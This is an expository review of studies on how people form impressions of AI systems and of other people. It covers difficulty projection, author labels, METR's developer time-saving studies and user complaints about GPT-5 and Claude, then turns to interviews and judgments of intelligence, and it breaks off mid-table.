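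One group worked with "Morgan", an AI that had a human-like logo and typed out its sample answers. The other group worked with the same AI, described as a "black box". After all 60 decisions, 34% of the Morgan group gave every question to the AI, compared with 15% of the black-box group. In the Morgan group 55% made the best choice, compared with 73% in the black-box group. The groups had only 59 and 58 members. In an earlier, larger sample, the black-box description also reduced the share who gave everything to the AI, but it did not increase the share who made the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute the lack of an increase to participants who misjudged which questions were hard for people, and they labelled the questions more clearly in the second sample. The reduction in giving everything to the AI is therefore better established than the increase in best choices.

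The feedback was also less informative than 60 decisions might suggest. If a participant gave half of the 30 easy questions to each side, their estimate of the true 12-point gap would have a standard error of about 16 points, and the AI would look better than people roughly a quarter of the time, even to someone with no preconceptions. This noise doesn't explain the difference between the groups, because both received the same kind of feedback. Calling the AI a "black box" did lower people's general expectations of it, but the difference was still about 20 points after the researchers adjusted for those expectations.

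An earlier study, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), also found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. To correct this expectation, people probably need to see separate results for each kind of task, and enough of them to reveal a difference.

### Mistakes that a person would not make

Two answers can be equally useless even if only one looks like a mistake a person could make. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches a parent's question to the closest one in a stock of questions whose answers the site's staff have checked, and shows that answer instead of writing its own. When it makes a mistake, it gives a good answer to the wrong question. For instance, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, it might explain where in the car to install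 one, or discuss brands of baby food.

The researchers selected five pairs of mistakes from real conversations. Both mistakes in a pair responded to the same question in different words, and parents had rated them equally useless. But parents thought a reasonable human was more likely to misunderstand the question in one of the two ways. The researchers then showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful answers, followed by either two of the more understandable mistakes or two of the stranger ones.

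Both groups lost confidence in Dewey after the mistakes, but the strange mistakes lowered people's estimates of its accuracy by 80% more and their trust by 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of those who had seen strange mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of those who had seen strange mistakes used the chatbot, compared with 3.3% of the other group. This last result is fragile because it rests on about 6 and 15 people.

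The two groups were judging the same chatbot, so a difference in its accuracy can't explain the difference in trust. Dreyfuss and Raux still leave open whether the reaction is an error. Someone who knows nothing about how Dewey matches questions has little to judge it by except how a person would behave, and a person who answered a question about car seats with advice on baby food would be a poor adviser. They add that people can misjudge each other in the same way, for example when a native speaker takes a foreigner's basic grammar mistakes as a sign of poor education.

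The result also means that a developer could gain trust by making a system's mistakes look more human, without making any fewer of them.

### The human generalization function

Projection by difficulty is one way people form a general opinion from a few observed answers. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies such inferences more broadly. Its *human generalization function*, $b(x \mid x', f)$, is a person's belief, after seeing model $f$ answer question $x'$, that the model will answer another question, $x$, correctly.

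To measure it, they asked people online how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different one, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks in law, mathematics, moral reasoning and other subjects. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers increasingly selected pairs likely to change it.

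BERT, a small language model trained on the survey, predicted with an AUC of 0.81 whether people would revise an estimate. It predicted a change more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). For example, it predicted that a correct answer to a simple question about colour would do little to change people's expectations for a complex chemistry question, but that a wrong answer would be more likely to change them. We would expect this if people treat easy questions as a minimum that any competent system should meet.

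Vafa and colleagues use an example to show how such inferences can make a better model perform worse in practice. Model A can answer every arithmetic question and nothing else. Model B can answer questions on arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. B is at least as good as A on every question. But users of A soon notice its limits and ask it only about arithmetic, where it is always right. Users of B see it handle advanced calculus and assume it can answer the easier questions too. If they ask equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of B's answers are wrong.

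### The result for high-stakes use

To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues compared BERT's predictions of people's beliefs with the actual answers of eight models: Alpaca 7B, three sizes of Llama 2, StripedHyena Nous 7B, Mistral Instruct 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They scored each prediction as

$$\ell_\alpha(y,b) = y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

Here $b$ is the person's belief that the model will be right, $y$ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $\alpha$ sets how much wrong answers matter. A user with a given $\alpha$ relies on the model only when $b$ is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. At $\alpha = 1$ that threshold is 50%, and at $\alpha = 99$ it is 99%, which might suit medical advice. The researchers then divided the total by its highest possible value, so that a perfect match scores 1.

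| Model | Score at 50% threshold | Score at 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored highest at the 50% threshold and lowest at the 99% threshold. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence, and that people may use these models where they fail.

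The reversal is weak evidence that GPT-4 would do more harm than Alpaca in high-stakes use. At the 99% threshold, wrong answers count 99 times as much as right ones, so the score is roughly 1 minus people's average confidence in the questions that the model got wrong. That confidence was a little over 60% for every model, and GPT-4's result differs from Alpaca's by only about one or two points, in a sample of 500 pairs of questions. Dividing by the highest possible value also removes the credit for making fewer mistakes. A model that fails 10% of questions would get nearly the same score as one that fails 40% if people were equally confident about the questions each got wrong, although the first would mislead its users much less often. The table is still good evidence that people can't foresee where a model will fail, whether it is large or small.

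The survey does contain clear cases where a success misled people. Llama 2 70B correctly answered an economics question about the share of extra income that people spend, and respondents who saw this became more confident that it would solve a short sum with negative numbers, which it got wrong. The model also tracked the positions of three football players through a series of swaps, then failed on an almost identical problem.

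### Predicting GPT-4o's choices

People also seem to use themselves as a model for AI when no answer is right or wrong. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) reports a January 2025 experiment in which 300 Americans made nine economic choices, such as how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a user, and earned a bonus if their predictions were close to the average choice of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

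For each problem, the researchers calculated an index of how far the predictions had moved from human behaviour towards the AI's:

$$\text{index} = 1 - \frac{|P-Y|}{|P-Y| + |P-X|}$$

$P$ is the average prediction, $Y$ is GPT-4o's average choice and $X$ is the participants' average choice. An index of 1 means that people predicted GPT-4o perfectly, and 0 means that they expected it to choose just as people do. In the giving problem, participants gave 27 tokens on average and predicted that GPT-4o would give 32, but it gave 49. The index for this problem is 0.20, the highest of the nine. The lowest is 0.08.

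GPT-4o was more generous than people expected, but less cooperative. In a prisoner's dilemma, where two players do best together if both cooperate but each gains by defecting, 57% of participants cooperated. They predicted that GPT-4o would cooperate 51% of the time, but it did so 10% of the time.

Participants also projected their individual tastes onto GPT-4o. Someone who gave ten tokens more than average predicted about three and a half more from GPT-4o. Another 300 people, who predicted the choices of other participants, projected their own tastes to a similar degree, but their average predictions were much more accurate. Regular users of AI predicted GPT-4o no better than others did.

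These results concern preferences, so they can't show what people think an AI finds difficult. GPT-4o also had to answer without reasoning first, and a model that reasons might choose differently. When He and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 1.5 models for comparison, the index stayed well below 0.5 in most cases, but in a few, the predictions were closer to the AI's choices than to people's.

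### Whether newer models' errors follow human difficulty

The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may make different errors. Projection misleads people only when the system they are using tends to fail on different tasks from the ones people find hard.

In mathematics, difficulty for people and difficulty for models now seem to be related, but only moderately. *RIDE* (2025) compares difficulty ratings from Art of Problem Solving, a maths education company, with the average accuracy of language models, and finds a rank correlation of −0.52. Unlike in the test of ChatGPT 3.5, human difficulty is a useful guide to which problems models fail, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. The two results aren't directly comparable, because *RIDE* uses expert ratings and several models, while the ChatGPT 3.5 test uses people's actual failures and a single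 model.

Training a model to reason may bring its errors closer to people's. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tests how well people and small models understand code deliberately made hard to read. Four reasoning models tended to do better on the tasks that people did better on, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.47, while the performance of models without such training was almost unrelated to people's.

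The match appears to weaken again among the strongest models. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested 142 people and 46 models on questions about everyday causes and effects. Questions that were hard for people were generally hard for the models too. But DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, which scored 90% and 87% against 71% for people, matched human responses less closely than some weaker models did. This may be partly because a model that rarely fails leaves few errors to compare.

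*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) also finds that as models improve, what they find hard diverges from what people find hard, because better models solve more of the problems that people struggle with. When these models reason for longer, the length of their reasoning increasingly tracks how hard the problem is for people rather than how likely the model is to fail. From a long reasoning trace, a user may therefore learn that people would find the question hard, but little about whether the answer is wrong.

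The relationship between what people find hard and what AI finds hard also varies between systems and tasks. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) uses questions from South Korea's university entrance exam, for which official error rates are available, and finds three different patterns across model families. Extra reasoning changed which questions the models solved as well as how many. The researchers turned multiple-choice questions into short-answer ones, so the official rates are only an approximate measure of difficulty. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) examines the grading of pupils' short answers and finds no reliable link between how much human graders agree on a question and how well language models grade it. However, disagreement among graders may reflect a vague question more than a hard one.

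Knowing one model's weak points may not help much in predicting another's. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) compares the failures of 12 recent models on common-sense questions with a hidden catch. Several weaker models tended to fail on the same questions, but Claude Opus 4.7 had the most unusual pattern of failures.

Even if human difficulty moderately predicts a system's errors, a mistake on an easy question is much weaker evidence about the system's ability than it would be about a person's. In the invented example, suppose that a strong system fails 10% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones, while a weak one fails 30% and 70%. Their overall failure rates are still 20% and 50%. An observer who was 80% sure that the system was strong should be 57% sure after one mistake on an easy question. The figure would be 62% if the system's errors were unrelated to human difficulty, and 21%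 for a person.

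## Source labels and regular use of a system

Human-difficulty projection is an expectation that people bring to an answer before they read it, and they also bring expectations about its source. They may have seen a label naming who or what wrote the answer, heard the system described in a certain way, or used it every day for a year. Each of these makes a source familiar, but they provide different information. A label is no evidence of whether a particular answer is right, and a general description is little better. A year of use can provide real evidence about a system if the user finds out which answers were wrong.

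### Author labels on identical arguments

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) tested whether source labels affect how people judge the soundness of an argument, which readers can assess without outside knowledge. In January 2026, 505 American adults each read 32 short comments on news articles and rated the logic of each from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy. In one comment, the writer argued that fear of snakes had saved many lives in Nepal, so people should stick to the tradition. The researchers assigned participants at random to be told that all the comments came from a human, from an AI, or from one assisted by the other, or to be given no source. In fact, people had written every comment with AI assistance.

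| Label | Logic of sound comments | Logic of fallacious comments | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 2.40 | 2.83 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 3.69 |

The labels made no clear difference to the ratings of sound comments. But readers who believed that a human was the main author rated the fallacious comments about 0.8 points higher than readers who believed that an AI was. They still preferred the sound comments, but by only 0.42 points, compared with 1.28 under the "AI" label. They also finished in about 25 minutes rather than 28, which suggests that they read less critically. They were about as confident in their ratings as everyone else.

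The "AI" label produced nearly the same ratings as no label, while the "human" labels made readers more lenient. The difference therefore seems to come from leniency toward human authors rather than prejudice against AI. The comparison isn't perfect, because readers without a label may have guessed at an author. Participants often took typos and emotional language as signs of a human and polished, generic writing as a sign of AI, and some disbelieved the label they saw.

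If raters know which answers come from a human expert and which come from a system, they may judge the expert's weak arguments more leniently, which would make the system look worse. The effect could be quite different in size, and perhaps in direction, for medical advice or computer code. Nahar and colleagues describe earlier findings as mixed. Readers often rate writing and news lower when AI was involved, but people sometimes prefer AI when making decisions. The experiment's labels didn't name a product, so the results can't show how a famous name would affect ratings.

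About two thirds of the participants used AI tools at least a few times a week, and Nahar and colleagues conclude that familiarity with AI may not protect people from the effect. It clearly occurred in a group made up mostly of regular users. However, they showed only that the effect remained after adjusting for participants' self-rated expertise. It could still have been weaker among heavy users than among light ones, which would suggest that experience offers some protection.

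### Language models as machines, tools or companions

A description can influence people before they have seen any answers. Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, made three videos of under five minutes with the same narrator, introduction and account of how language models learn from data. The rest of each video presented the models as *machines*, explaining how they generate text; as *tools*, describing what they are useful for; or as *companions* with intentions of their own. In November 2024, 470 people without specialist knowledge watched one of the videos or none, then rated on seven-point scales how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

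The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. It increased ratings for cognitive capacities such as reasoning (5.00 against 4.47) and for emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), but not for physiological ones. The difference remained when the researchers excluded the five capacities the video mentioned, so viewers generalized beyond what they had heard.

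Crediting the models with more of a mind did not make people trust them more. Trust in their outputs averaged 4.31 after the companion video and 4.77 after the tool video. Evaluators therefore can't learn whether people trust a system's answers by asking them how intelligent or human-like it seems.

The effect on behaviour was weaker still. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues showed the videos to 604 new participants and again found that the companion video raised the ratings of mental capacities. Participants also answered eight difficult factual questions with prepared answers from a fictitious system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half of both the right and the wrong answers contradicted themselves. Participants agreed with Theta about 75% of the time, and the groups differed by only about two percentage points, which could easily be chance.

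The machine video seemed to make people more alert to contradictions. Across all groups, agreement was 85% when an answer was consistent and 62% when it contradicted itself. In the machine group, the figures were 87% and 57%. This alertness had no obvious benefit in the experiment, because Theta's contradictory answers were right as often as its consistent ones, but a contradiction is a better sign of error in ordinary use.

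In the same experiment, some participants rated Theta's mental capacities before they worked with its answers and others rated them afterwards. In the companion group, cognitive ratings were lower among those who had already worked with the answers (5.41 against 5.83), and the tool group showed a similar drop. As in the lecture experiments, direct experience may have weakened the effect of a description. But there was no clear drop across all participants, and the analysis was exploratory, so this effect is uncertain.

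### Believed and measured time savings among developers

People who use AI at work often judge it by how much time it saves them, which depends on the task and how they work as well as on the system. A programmer may know exactly how good a model's code is and still underestimate the time it takes to check and repair it.

In 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared developers' beliefs about how AI affected their speed with measured times. Sixteen experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in software projects that they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI, which mostly meant the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. According to the study's abstract, which Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces, the developers expected AI to cut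 their time by 24% and afterwards believed that it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use AI.

The confidence interval for the slowdown is 2% to 39%, so the slowdown may have been small, but even 2% is far from a 20% saving. The developers' belief barely changed during the study. One likely reason is that they did each task only once, with or without AI, and never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Ordinary use doesn't provide that comparison either, no matter how long it continues.

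METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, and METR considers the data unreliable. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and the cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. These are probably the tasks where AI helps most, so the true time saving may well be larger. A participant in the earlier trial also describes, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk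 doing without AI.

The 19% slowdown therefore applies to the tools of early 2025, and METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI by early 2026. The follow-up does not compare believed and measured savings again, so developers' estimates may have become more accurate as the tools improved, or their optimism may have grown too. Regular use has made the question harder to study, because the people who rely most on AI are the least willing to do half their tasks without it.

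### Gains reported by heavier users

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking separately how AI affected the speed and the value of their work. The two can differ a good deal. For example, AI may let a researcher build an interactive dashboard much faster, even though the project hardly needs one. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but said the value of their work had increased only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

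People who used AI more, or had used it for longer, reported larger gains in value. They may have become better at using it. But people who gain a lot from AI, or believe they do, also have more reason to use it, and frequent use could itself inflate the estimates. The survey can't separate these explanations, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans towards thinking that they knew about the 2025 trial and corrected their estimates, but it also considers that they may have corrected too much or do different work. If the first explanation is right, learning about a specific error corrected estimates that long use of the tools had not. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated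 their gains.

### Simple tasks and the cost of asking

Non-programmers also make overestimates of this kind. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,691 people on tasks such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake or writing a short thank-you message. In one experiment, some people predicted how long the tasks would take, and others did them either alone or with OpenAI's GPT-4o in a chat window on the same page.

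| | Predicted time | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99.0 s | 93.7 s |
| With AI | 43.3 s | 86.2 s |
| Saving | 55.7 s | 7.5 s |

People had a good idea of how long they would need alone, but they expected to need only half as long with AI as they actually did. On the easier versions of the tasks, AI made them about ten seconds slower. They expected help from another, highly intelligent participant to save only about 11 seconds, far less than they expected AI to save.

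The disappointing result is weak evidence about GPT-4o's ability, because writing the prompt took 48.7 seconds on average, more than half of the total time, and a perfect model would have needed a prompt too. These participants could have known exactly how well GPT-4o adds two numbers and still misjudged whether asking it was worthwhile.

Yu and colleagues then tested whether use corrects the mistake. They had 592 people begin with two tasks done with AI, two tasks done alone, or no tasks, and then let everyone choose whether to use AI for two easy tasks. Those who had started with AI chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. Starting with AI also weakened agreement with the correct statement that working alone was faster, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, though participants on the whole still agreed with it.

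Yu and colleagues see a risk of a feedback loop in which using a system strengthens people's belief that it saves time, and that belief encourages more use. But they took their measurements right after two tasks, and people may have just kept using the method they started with. The experiment doesn't show that the effect would last a week or that it would grow.

### AI literacy and overconfidence

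In a study led by Aalto University in Finland, people who considered themselves more AI-literate were more overconfident about their results with ChatGPT. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that about 500 people solved logical reasoning problems from the American Law School Admission Test, and half of the participants used ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users did better than the others but overestimated how well they had done, although they could earn extra money for judging their performance accurately. Most of them sent ChatGPT a single prompt per question and accepted the answer.

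People who think highly of their abilities in general would rate themselves highly on both AI literacy and the test, which could produce this pattern even if knowledge of AI had no effect. The finding therefore doesn't show that learning about AI makes people overconfident, but it is a reason not to rely on self-declared experts to judge their own results.

People who overestimate their score with ChatGPT may be overestimating ChatGPT or their own ability to catch its mistakes. These errors are hard to tell apart where people copied its answers unchecked, as many seem to have done, because their score was then largely ChatGPT's.

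### The missing test of exposure alone

The evidence is thin for a pure exposure effect, in which people rate a system more highly just because they have encountered it often, without having learned anything about its ability. METR's survey compares people who chose how much to use AI. Yu and colleagues assigned use at random, but for only two tasks, and they asked about time saved, not ability. In the experiment with Theta, use seemed to lower people's opinion of the system, if it had any effect, but Theta was built to fail half the time.

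A direct test would randomly assign people to one of two systems with equal test scores, let them use it for several weeks and then have them rate new answers from both. None of the studies described here did this. Without such a test, there is no good basis for discounting a regular user's opinion by a fixed amount, since regular users may have learned things about the system that a newcomer couldn't know.

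### Complaints about GPT-5 and Claude

Regular users' complaints can be hard to interpret. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's usual model, from most users' options. Many objected, often because they missed GPT-4o's warmer manner. In posts on X the next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that paying subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. He admitted that the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways.

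That may partly reflect attachment to a familiar system, but Altman also disclosed that the component that chooses a model for each request had failed for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem much less capable. Users were therefore reacting to the loss of a model they knew, to a cooler tone and, for some hours, to worse answers. His statements don't show how much each contributed.

In the same month, users of Claude complained that its answers had deteriorated. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) confirms that some of them had. The company could not at first distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, but as they continued, it investigated and found three faults in its infrastructure. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, affecting 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst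 hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

Anthropic's own evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Tests can also miss a fault that affects few requests. If a hypothetical fault affected 0.8% of requests and cut accuracy on those from 80% to 40%, overall accuracy would fall only from 80% to 79.7%. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by more than a percentage point. In the actual incident, once a conversation had reached the wrong server, its later messages tended to go there too, so some users saw many bad answers in a row while most saw none. Those who gave Claude the same kind of work every day could also compare the bad answers with earlier ones.

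Users' complaints about Claude were good evidence that something had changed, but poor evidence of what. Some suspected Anthropic of deliberately lowering quality when demand was high, but the company denied it. Anthropic also didn't say in its statement how many complaints came from people whose requests had gone wrong. Other users may have read that Claude was getting worse and begun to notice mistakes it had always made.

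## What happens when impressions of people are checked against tests

Anthropic checked its own systems for faults, which users couldn't do, and found out which complaints about Claude were justified. Judgments of people are often easier to check. An interviewer's prediction that a student will do well can be compared with the student's grades, and a stranger who seems clever can take an intelligence test. Psychologists and doctors have made many such comparisons, and they usually find that impressions contain some information, but less than the people who form them believe. In a few cases, the test was misleading rather than the impression.

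### Interviews and students' grades

In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks each candidate whatever seems useful at the time. *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) tested whether such interviews help people predict a student's grades. At Carnegie Mellon University, 76 students each interviewed a fellow student for 20 minutes, then predicted that student's grade point average (GPA) for one semester. Before predicting, they learned the student's earlier GPA, which the researchers told them was the best statistical predictor of grades at the university. Most then made the same kind of prediction for a second student, whom they had not interviewed.

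The predictions correlated with the actual grades at 0.31 after an interview and at 0.61 without one. The earlier GPA alone correlated at 0.65, so the interviewers would have predicted grades better by using only the GPA they already had.

Correlations are easier to picture as the chance of ranking two people correctly. If the judgments and the true values both follow a bell curve, that chance is

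$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

with the arcsine in radians. A correlation of 0 gives 50%, the same as tossing a coin. With an interview, the students would have put two people in the right order about 60% of the time, and without one about 71% of the time.

Dana and colleagues attribute the drop to *dilution*. An interview produces dozens of details with little or no bearing on grades, and people who hear them rely less on the one fact that matters. In lens model terms, they shift weight from a good cue to poor ones.

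In one condition, interviewers could ask only yes-or-no or either-or questions, and after a break halfway through, the student secretly stopped answering truthfully. The student then said yes if the first letters of the question's last two words came from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. "Do you enjoy maths exams?" would get a yes because M and E are both in the first half.

The interviews still ran smoothly. On a four-point scale, these interviewers rated their ability to infer a lot about the person at 2.85, compared with 2.72 after truthful answers to the same kinds of question and 2.80 after an ordinary conversation. Their predictions were also no less accurate. But the interviewees had been truthful for the first ten minutes, so the interviewers could have learned something real before the break.

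In a second experiment, another 64 students watched a recorded interview in which the answers were either truthful or random from beginning to end. Again, the two groups felt they had learned the same amount. The researchers then revealed that half of the recordings were random and asked each student which kind they had seen. Of the 32 who had watched a random interview, 19 thought it was truthful.

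Dana and colleagues call this *sensemaking*, the ability to build a coherent story from almost any answers. They describe a woman who got a job offer on the spot after a panel interview. One interviewer had been impressed by her composure despite arriving 25 minutes late. Someone had given her the wrong time, and she believed she was early. Nobody on the panel asked a question that would have revealed this, and a candidate who knew she was late and didn't care would have looked just as calm.

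The evidence that interviews make predictions less accurate is weaker than the evidence that they make people overconfident. In the second experiment, predictions were about equally accurate with a recorded interview (0.28) and without one (0.26). When the researchers combined both experiments, interviews still lowered accuracy, but the combined data covered only 15 semester results. The students also made their no-interview prediction last, after practising once. But neither experiment showed any benefit from the interview, and the random answers did not change people's confidence in either.

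Dana and colleagues described the set-up to 169 other students and asked which kind of interview they would want for making accurate predictions. Most expected the opposite result, with 57% preferring an interview with random answers to no interview.

### Structured interviews and statistical prediction

Employers and universities rely on unstructured interviews to decide whom to hire or admit. In 1979, a new law forced the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more applicants, whom it had rejected largely because of their interviews. Dana and colleagues recount that by the end of medical school and a further year of training, these students did not differ meaningfully from the others in academic or clinical performance, honours or drop-out rate. The interviews had apparently added no useful information to the applications.

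Interviews predict job performance better when every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers by a fixed scheme, much like the rubrics that evaluators can write for AI answers. Dana and colleagues cite reviews from 1988 to 1994 that found this advantage for such *structured interviews* over unstructured ones. A reanalysis by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), which lowered many earlier estimates, put the correlation with job performance at 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. At those correlations, structured interviews would rank two candidates correctly about 64% of the time, compared with 56% for unstructured ones.

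A formula can also replace the expert's final judgment. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared *clinical prediction*, in which an expert weighs the information in their head, with *statistical prediction*, in which a formula combines it. Grove and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 such comparisons from medicine and psychology and found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the formulas were clearly better in a third to almost half of the studies, and the experts in 6% to 16%. The experts did worse relative to the formulas when their information included an interview.

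Experts don't predict better than formulas overall. Meehl argued that they would if they were good at spotting the exceptions that formulas miss, which defenders of expert judgment often cite. In his own example, a formula that correctly predicts a man's weekly trip to the cinema will fail in the week he breaks his leg, though any acquaintance would have known about the injury.

Dana and colleagues point out that this answer treats all mistakes as equally serious. A hospital might accept several slightly worse hires if one interview reveals a dangerous surgeon. An expert could therefore be less accurate on average and still be worth consulting. But this is true only if the expert can tell real warning signs from false ones, and people who find a coherent personality in random answers will probably see some warning signs that aren't there.

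### Voice and video quality

Candidates also gain or lose from things that have nothing to do with the job. In *Audiovisual quality impacts assessments of job candidates in video interviews*, participants rated candidates as more hirable when the picture and sound were good (6.91) than when they were poor (6.33), a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. In the second of two experiments, the researchers warned participants about this bias beforehand, and the difference was just as large. Participants did not clearly like the candidates in the better videos more, so liking is unlikely to explain the result.

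Disfluent speech also makes people seem less capable. In *Social and Cognitive Impressions of Adults Who Do and Do Not Stutter*, listeners heard recordings of people reading aloud and judged those who stuttered to have lower cognitive ability. The readers hadn't chosen the words or arguments in the text, so listeners had almost nothing to judge them by except their delivery.

People can seem more intelligent when others hear them speak than when others read the same words. *The sound of intellect* (Schroeder and Epley, 2015) describes an experiment in which 18 business students recorded short pitches to the employer they most wanted to work for, and 162 visitors to a Chicago museum watched a pitch, listened to it or read a transcript. The visitors rated the speaker's intellect against that of an average candidate on a scale from −5 to 5. The average rating was 0.91 among those who heard the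 pitch and −0.70 among those who read it. Adding video to the sound made no clear difference (1.09). The students had not expected to do better when people could hear them.

In later experiments, Schroeder and Epley had actors and untrained adults read the candidates' written pitches aloud. This also raised the ratings, even though another person's voice could not reveal how the candidate thinks. When candidates speak for themselves, hearing them might make the judgment more accurate or only more favourable. This experiment can't show which, because nobody measured the candidates' intelligence.

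### Judging intelligence from brief observation

*The Sounds and Sights of Intelligence* (Gifford and Reynolds, 2001) compared 13 features of how people sounded and looked with their intelligence test scores and with strangers' impressions of their intelligence. Five of the features together accounted for nearly half of the variation in measured intelligence, with the audible ones much more informative than the visible ones. The strangers sensibly relied mostly on what they heard. They were more accurate with sound alone than with sound and picture together, so the picture may have distracted them, as interviews distracted the students at Carnegie Mellon.

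In a larger German experiment, Heine and colleagues studied what makes someone a good judge of intelligence. As Hedrih (2026) reports in *Intelligent people are better judges of the intelligence of others*, an article on the news site PsyPost, 198 people watched 50 one-minute videos and rated the intelligence of the person in each on a five-point scale. The people in the videos read out a weather report, described a recent enjoyable experience, explained what "symmetry" means or acted in a short role play. They and the judges had taken the same three cognitive ability tests.

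Some judges were consistently more accurate than others. Those who scored higher on the tests tended to be more accurate, as did those who were better at recognising emotions and those who were more satisfied with their lives. Women were no more accurate than men, and empathy, openness and social curiosity didn't help. The good judges relied more on how clearly people articulated their words and on the content and vocabulary of what they said, both of which tracked intelligence. Most of the judges were university students, many of them in psychology, so other people may do less well.

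Dunkel and Murphy (2014), in *Predicting Intellectual Ability and Scholastic Outcomes with a Single Item*, cite an earlier experiment in which people could not judge speakers' intelligence accurately from transcripts of conversations alone, but did better than chance when they could also observe the speakers' nonverbal behaviour. The task may explain why the speakers' words alone were not enough. Explaining symmetry reveals more about a person's thinking than chatting with a stranger does, and small talk reads much the same whoever produces it. No experiment described here tests this explanation directly.

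Faces alone reveal very little about intelligence. In *Detection of Psychopathic Traits in Emotional Faces*, 89 people rated the intelligence of 30 faces, and the average correlation between their ratings and scores on a reasoning test that uses figures was only 0.13. Individual raters' correlations ranged from −0.44 to 0.46, though with only 30 faces much of that range may be chance. Kleisner, Chvátalová and Flegr (2014), in *Perceived Intelligence Is Associated with Measured Intelligence in Men but Not Women*, had people rate photographs of 40 men and 40 women and found that the ratings were related to IQ only for the men. Dunkel and Murphy also mention a study of photographs of the same people at different ages. Its raters did better than chance at several of those ages, but most of the relationships disappeared once the researchers adjusted for attractiveness.

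Even people who know someone personally judge that person's intelligence with limited accuracy. *Twins Assessing Their Own and Parental Intelligence* reports that measured intelligence correlated at 0.29 with ratings by acquaintances and at 0.32 with self-ratings.

Brief observation can look more accurate than this. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings* summarises a meta-analysis by Ambady and Rosenthal, which found an average correlation of 0.39 between strangers' judgments from short observations and outcomes such as teaching effectiveness or a supervisor's evaluation. Longer observation did not improve accuracy. But a supervisor's evaluation is itself partly an impression, and a pleasant voice may raise both the stranger's rating and the supervisor's.

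### Preschool teachers' ratings

The most accurate impressions in this research came from preschool teachers in Berkeley, California. Three teachers who had worked with a child for at least five months sorted 100 descriptions, such as "cries easily", from most to least typical of the child. Another description was "high intellectual capacity". Many children were rated at both three and four, by different teachers each time, and Dunkel and Murphy averaged the ratings. The averages correlated at 0.69 with the children's IQ at 11 and 0.67 with their IQ at 18.

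| Basis of the judgment | Compared with | Correlation | Chance of ranking two people correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a face | Figural reasoning test | 0.13 | 54% |
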